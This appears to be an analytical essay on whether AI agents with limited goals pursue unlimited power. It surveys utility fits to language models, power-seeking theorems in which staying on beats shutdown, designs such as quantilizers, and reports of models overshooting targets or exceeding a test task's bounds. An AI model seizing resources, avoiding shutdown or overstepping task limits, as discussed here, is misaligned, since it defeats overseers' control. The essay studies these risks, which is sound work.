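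An ascribed utility function is informative if it predicts choices that we didn't use to construct it. It can do this even when many options tie for best. For example, "it avoids red" leaves three quarters of the options open, but it is still a prediction, because choosing even one red lamp would count against it.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always says "A" counts as indifferent.

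They then modelled the utility of each outcome as a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and variance. To predict a choice between two outcomes, they divided the difference between the means by the square root of the summed variances. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first outcome with probability

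$$\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$$

The fit could have failed, because only 1,000 adjustable numbers have to account for 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and a parrot counts as the same outcome in every question. If the parrot counted as a different outcome in each question, no set of answers could be inconsistent. But since it doesn't, a model could easily prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would form such cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

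Mazeika and colleagues looked for three further signs of utility maximization and found that all of them were stronger in more capable models. The utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. In 20 small scenarios in which one state could lead to another, the value the models placed on earlier states more closely matched the value of the states they could lead to. This pattern disappeared when the chances of moving between states were unrealistic. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest ones named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

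Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this if asked directly. To calculate these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form $a\ln N + b$ to the utility of *N* units of a good. The curves often fitted very well, but a logarithm never levels off, so a good fit doesn't show that a model's utility keeps rising beyond the quantities tested.

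These results are good evidence that the larger models' answers follow a fairly consistent ranking, but they don't show that the models steer outcomes. The answers had no effect on whether the outcomes they describe happened, so their MEG with respect to those outcomes is zero. The question about paintings doesn't change this, since naming a painting doesn't rescue it from a fire. MacDermott and colleagues had already remarked that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. A thermostat, by contrast, controls a room's temperature but can't state a preference. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but they also say that their findings don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

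To find out whether a model steers towards the outcomes it ranks highly, researchers would have to let it take actions that affect those outcomes. They could then check whether the utilities fitted to its answers predict its actions, and whether the outcomes differ from what would have happened without the model.

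## Whether limited goals lead to limited action

Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an agent with an easily satisfied goal won't necessarily stop once it has achieved it. One of his examples is an AI that runs a factory and wants to make at least a million paperclips. A sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, so it always has some reason to do more, and a powerful agent might do a great deal more.

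### The last doubt about ten paperclips

The argument also applies to a goal of ten paperclips. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has at least ten clips and 0 if it has fewer. It has counted ten, but it may have miscounted, or one of the clips may be a bent piece of wire, so it puts the probability of success at 0.99. A recount would raise this to 0.999, an expected utility gain of 0.009, which is reason enough to recount if the agent cares about nothing else. A better camera might then raise the probability to 0.9999, and a lock on the door might raise it to 0.99999.

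All the gains in expected utility after the first count total at most 0.01, but there is no last gain. Although the goal can be fully met, the agent chooses between lotteries, and if some doubt about success always remains, there can always be a better lottery. When the probability of success has *k* nines, the agent's expected utility is $1-10^{-k}$, which never reaches 1, like the utility of the agent that always wants another coin.

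So far, this shows only that the agent keeps acting. It would act drastically only if the best remaining ways to reduce its doubt were drastic, such as seizing a factory to make spare clips or locking up anyone who might move the ten it has.

Now suppose each step cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth but carries a penalty of 0.001 units of utility. The agent takes the step from 0.99 to 0.999, which gains 0.009 before the penalty, but not the next one, which would gain only 0.0009. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, at a millionth of a unit, the agent takes just three more steps and stops at 0.999999.

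The result is different if doubt shrinks slowly. Suppose *n* units of effort leave a doubt of 0.01/*n*, so that halving the doubt takes twice the total effort. If each unit costs *c*, the agent does best to minimize

$$\frac{0.01}{n} + cn, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n = \sqrt{0.01/c}$$

If each unit of effort lowers the agent's utility by one millionth, the agent uses 100 units. If each unit lowers it by a millionth of that amount, the agent uses 100,000. The agent's effort therefore depends on how fast effort removes doubt and how much utility each unit takes away, and the goal of having ten clips specifies neither.

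A cost also has to lower the agent's own utility to restrain it. People sometimes say that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim assumes something about the agent's desires. So does the claim that costs will hold the agent back. If the agent's utility depends only on the ten clips, taking other people's property doesn't in itself lower that utility. A badly chosen cost may not help much either. An agent whose utility falls with each recount, but not with the damage it does, could prefer one takeover to several recounts.

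Drastic action may also put the goal itself at risk. Suppose the agent already has a 0.999 chance of success. Taking over a factory would raise this to 0.999999 if it worked, but if it failed, people would take the clips away. The takeover is worth attempting only if the risk of failure is below about one in a thousand. An agent that wants as many clips as possible, and would go from ten clips to a million, should accept any risk up to 99.999%. A satiable goal can therefore make an agent very reluctant to take drastic action that might fail, but not drastic action that is almost certain to work. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) similarly concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless seeking it has serious downsides or their prospects without it are already very good.

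### Where the argument fails

Limiting the scope of a goal doesn't limit the means an agent might use to achieve it. An agent that cares only whether box 1 of 100 holds a clip could still use the other 99 boxes, and the rest of the building, to make that more certain. It has a reason to do so as long as something outside box 1 can affect the chance of success.

A deadline limits the agent's actions more. If only the clips on the desk at noon today matter, nothing the agent does after noon can raise its expected utility, however unsure it is that it succeeded. Before noon, it has time for only some of the possible precautions. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

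The deadline doesn't ensure that the agent stops acting at noon. After noon the agent is indifferent, and as with the cleaner in the gallery, indifference doesn't guarantee inaction. The agent may also doubt its clock. If it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that noon hasn't come yet, guarding the clips still has a small positive expected value.

Preferences over actions can remove the doubt. If an agent wants only to count the clips once and report the number, it can usually tell whether it is doing that, and a factory wouldn't help. But a rule about all its future conduct brings the problem back, because the agent could spend resources making sure it never breaks the rule.

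*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that *Superintelligence* also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers two existing kinds of account, one based on raising probabilities, and argues that neither supports dangerous conclusions. But if an agent with the goal of making ten paperclips maximizes expected utility, raising the probability of reaching that goal is an improvement by definition. The premise is open to doubt only because a real system may not maximize expected utility.

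### Helpful and worth pursuing

Bostrom's broader claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it, as does Thorstad in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

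Thorstad adds that a catastrophe requires a third claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. For the agent with ten clips, only the first claim is easy to establish, because a factory would help it a little.

Several theorems are meant to predict what agents will do when we don't know their goals. They all concern "most" or "random" utility functions, but the meaning of these terms differs between theorems.

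### Counting permutations

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well an agent can do from there on average over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

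Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts the current state's reward, *R*(*s*), because power concerns the future. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

One theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions of the environment. If the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of those available after the second, the first action is optimal at least as often for "most" reward functions. This means that if a reward function's values are reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so staying on tends to be optimal.

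*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these outcomes, one to each, survival is best in four of the six possible assignments.

The result covers satiable goals, but these goals produce many ties, and ties count for neither side. For an agent that can reach any of 100 final states, one of which is shutdown, and that likes some of them equally and dislikes the rest equally, the permutations divide as follows.

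| States the agent likes | Staying on strictly better | Tie | Shutdown strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 75 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The theorem is true in every row, but when the agent likes three quarters of the states, as localdeity's agent does, three quarters of the permutations give it no reason to avoid shutdown. These figures assume that the agent can reach any state with certainty. If it could only make a liked state very probable, its options might no longer tie, in which case Bostrom's argument would apply again.

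Permuting the utilities of a limited-scope goal, however, almost never preserves its limited scope, because permutation keeps the number of best states but not the pattern they form. "A clip in box 1" is satisfied in half of the $2^{100}$ states of the shelf. Almost every permutation of it is satisfied in a random-looking half that depends on all 100 boxes. Only 200 of the possible halves are defined by whether a particular box is full or empty. A result about most permutations of a limited-scope goal is therefore almost entirely about goals whose scope isn't limited.

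### What retargeting adds

Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as its decision-making is "retargetable". Roughly, this means that whenever some setting of its goal leads it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of the goal's values leads it to choose from a larger set instead. If the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

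This covers satisficers, which choose at random among options whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 3 in the Pac-Man example, two outcomes reach it in every permutation. In the two permutations where death has utility 0, Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, he chooses death half the time, which again counts as a tie.

The result also covers agents that minimize utility and agents that ignore it and pick a final outcome at random. If only one of 100 possible outcomes is shutdown, a random choice avoids it 99% of the time, even though the agent is not pursuing survival. For all these agents, most possible outcomes require them to stay on.

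Counting utility functions can also favour actions that kill the agent. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except going down the ladder is fatal. Most utility functions over later outcomes then favour the ladder. But if the agent cares only about which move it makes, most utility functions favour a fatal move, because four of the five moves are fatal. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargeting over actions seems less worrying than retargeting over outcomes, though also less useful in practice.

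A learning method that can't leave the game's first room isn't retargetable to the other rooms, whatever reward it receives. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable methods to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power, though they acknowledge that this is speculation.

Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any actual agent from the permutations. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down, however many permutations of its values would keep it running. The usual reply is that the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations. But a designer who tries to build an agent that wants ten paperclips and fails is far more likely to get one that wants eleven, or wants staples, than one whose utilities are assigned at random to the states of the world.

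He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can explore but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or agents would see its states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The second possibility applies most fully to an agent with a limited-scope goal, because it is indifferent between states that differ only in things it doesn't care about.

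### Drawing desires at random

Gallow draws an agent's desires at random instead of permuting them. Every possible world has the same expected value for the agent, the probabilities are symmetric around that value, and the values of different worlds are independent. A world's description includes the agent's actions, so the agent can also have desires about what it does.

Under these assumptions, in a single choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, biases appear. If the values also follow a normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. The spread of the expected utilities an option might have is proportional to

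$$\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$$

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the option leads to world *W*. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. The option with the wider spread is more likely to come out best of the three, and also more likely to come out worst.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping present desires and a bias towards having more choices later. For example, if shutdown leads to one world while staying on lets the agent choose among three, each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, so it stays on three times out of four. He finds no general bias towards resources, survival or self-improvement. An agent that enhances its own mind might even leave more to chance, since it can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

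This model almost entirely excludes bounded goals. An agent that cares only about box 1 values two worlds equally if they differ only in box 2, but when values are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the probability that two worlds have equal value is zero. A goal with only two values can satisfy the more general assumptions, but only if the agent is equally likely to like or dislike each world. A three-quarters chance of liking each world, for example, would break the required symmetry. The milk example shows how one bounded goal favours modest means, but the propositions about random desires don't apply to it.

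### Easy to please and hard to please

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of utility functions. His model has finitely many outcomes with utilities between 0 and 1, and any permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original. Every region of possible utility functions has positive probability, though complete indifference has probability zero. All the utility functions are bounded, and the model allows satiable goals. Even so, permuting utilities across outcomes turns most limited-scope goals into wider-scope ones.

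He defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. If one position offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. A stronger notion of power requires the first position to extend the second's range of lotteries in every direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything then prefers the first position. It can take the best lottery available in the second and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

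This generalizes the step from 0.99 to 0.999 and shows that the paperclip argument requires uncertainty. A position can be extended in every direction only if each of its lotteries gives every outcome some chance of happening, so an agent in such a position can't be certain of its ten clips. If it could be, the extra power would be of no use to it.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of agent choosing between two positions, with ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

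| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome | 1 | 0.92 |
| Likes one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please, because many outcomes are tied for best under its goal, wants a veto, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote its favourite outcome. We therefore can't predict which power a random agent would seek without knowing how common each kind of agent is.

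Here is how the three approaches compare.

| Result | "Most" or "random" means | Satiable goals | Limited-scope goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues; Turner and Tadepalli | Counting the permutations of each utility function | Covered, with many ties | Covered, but most permutations widen the scope |
| Gallow | Drawing the value of each world independently | Largely excluded | Probability zero if values are normal |
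| Tarsney | Any distribution that treats all outcomes alike | Allowed | Allowed, but permutations are equally likely |

An agent may also have preferences about power itself. Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, so no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, and random agents might still favour power on balance. This argument doesn't carry over to an agent built to follow particular rules, because we do know something about it.

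### Designs that limit the pursuit

If a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited action, a designer can also limit how the agent pursues the goal. Suppose the paperclip agent can stop now with a 0.99 chance of success, recount for 0.999, or seize a factory for 0.999999. A maximizer seizes the factory. A satisficer that accepts any chance of success above 0.95 may choose any of the three, including seizing the factory.

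Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans people would normally use for the task. It ranks the plans by expected utility and chooses at random from the best fraction *q*, weighting each plan by its base probability. No plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

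Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and only one involves seizing a factory. With *q* = 0.1, the agent picks from the best 100, so the chance of a seizure is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.1} = 0.01$$

If the other 99 plans each succeed with probability 0.999, the agent succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Its expected utility is about 0.001 lower than the maximizer's, and it avoids the seizure 99% of the time. Its distribution over plans diverges from the base distribution by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A quantilizer thus limits how far it narrows its choice of plans, whatever the size of its target set.

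This protection weakens with repetition, and over 100 independent choices the chance of at least one seizure rises to about 63%. The protection also depends on the base distribution. If 5% of the base plans were harmful and all of them ranked near the top, half of the agent's choices would be harmful. Turner and Tadepalli show that quantilizers also tend to choose from larger sets of outcomes, but they assume that the base distribution gives every option the same probability. A base distribution drawn from ordinary human behaviour doesn't meet that assumption, so their result doesn't show that a quantilizer using one would seek power.

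An aspiration-based agent tries to hit a target instead of getting as much as it can. In the simplest version, it makes the expected amount of something equal to a set number. For example, if it should bring home five apples on average and the market sells them in packs of three, it can buy two packs with probability 2/3 and one pack with probability 1/3. If its target is a 0.99 chance of having ten paperclips, a 0.999 chance misses that target, so Bostrom's argument gives it no reason to raise the chance further.

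An agent can meet its target on average and still be unsafe. If it has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could do so in expectation by tossing a weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Designers of these agents therefore have them mix less extreme actions at each step and adjust the target as they go. Many policies achieve the same average, so designers can add further criteria, such as changing the environment as little as possible. The agent is guaranteed to achieve the average only if its model of the world is correct.

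### Keeping expected utility in a range

In *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong designs an agent whose only goal is to keep the expected value of some utility *U* within a range, say between 4 and 6. Suppose the agent has three actions, which set *U* to 0, 5 and 10. One action will be removed at random, and the agent must decide in advance what it would choose from each remaining pair.

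| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |

Only the two policies with an expected *U* of 5 are acceptable, and both involve circular choices. Under one, the agent chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No utility function over the three results fits these choices. The agent could also randomize, since it accepts a coin toss between 0 and 10 even though it accepts neither result on its own. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over those results allows this.

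A satisficer doesn't have this problem, because it never rejects a policy for having too much expected utility, but for the same reason it can turn into a maximizer. Armstrong's agent can't simply maximize, but it can come close by mixing an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency. For example, if the paperclip agent must keep its expected utility between 0.95 and 0.995, it could plan to seize the factory with probability 0.97 and throw away all its clips with probability 0.03. Armstrong accepts that this remains possible, and says that in this respect the design isn't really better than a satisficer.

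A reader raised Bostrom's worry that an agent that wants to stay within a range might acquire unlimited resources to raise the probability of staying there from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answered that the range applies to expected utility. If the range runs from 0.8 to 1, a policy with a 90% chance of utility 1 and a 10% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, which is already inside it. Doubts about sensors or calculations might lower the 90% to 89%, which is still acceptable. The agent therefore doesn't need the extra resources, though nothing stops it from acquiring them.

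The answer depends on applying the range to the average of *U*. If the agent instead maximized the probability that *U* itself falls between 4 and 6, it would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer with a satiable goal, and any remaining doubt about whether *U* was in that range would matter again.

Information can be a problem for Armstrong's agent too. Suppose it wants to keep the probability it assigns to some claim between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video would show whether the claim is true, the agent does best not to watch it, because watching would move the probability outside that range.

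### Behaviour of language models

We can't read a utility function off a language model, so researchers have tested whether models respect limits in the goals they are given. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) uses tasks modelled on biology and economics, with simplified observations. Some tasks involve homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target value because both too much and too little are undesirable, as with food or body temperature. A model may have to keep several quantities near their targets at once. Other tasks require it to balance several objectives that have no upper limit.

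Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude in *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the worry about runaway maximization in reinforcement learning clearly applies to language models too. Over long runs, the models sometimes switched to increasing a single quantity without limit, even when the task gave it a target or required balancing it with other objectives.

This is evidence against assuming that a model will respect a bound because its instructions contain one. It doesn't support Bostrom's argument, which concerns an agent that actually has a bounded goal and keeps acting to become more certain that it has achieved it. Overshooting the target is a failure on a homeostatic task, so a model that goes far past a target it can observe isn't making success more certain.

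Thorstad discusses a similar example from earlier research. An agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys beyond the number of chests were useless for the intended task, but the agent had apparently come to value keys themselves. Thorstad thinks such simple systems are weak evidence about models trained on almost every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave moral reasons. But the *BioBlue* failures appeared over long runs of decisions, which a single answer doesn't test.

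*SimulCost* (2026) gives evidence from a more practical task, in which language models choose settings for physics simulations and every attempt counts against them. Experts who read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs found that some models reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the best one, even though their instructions said that all attempts would count. Others chose resolutions far finer than the task required. This is closer to what Bostrom's agent does, because a finer resolution can give extra assurance. But the experts also found models that stopped too soon, accepting a result without checking other warning signs. *SimulCost* attributes these failures to poor judgment about when a result is good enough, which can lead to too little effort as well as too much.

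METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had gone beyond the bounds of a test task, but we can't infer from this behaviour alone what utility function, if any, would describe them.

To separate the two explanations for doing too much, researchers could give a model a goal such as collecting ten items, and vary how reliable its count is and how large a penalty each further action carries. If uncertainty about the count causes the extra actions, the model should take fewer of them when the count becomes reliable or the penalty becomes large. If the model has stopped treating ten as enough, a perfectly reliable count of ten should make little difference.
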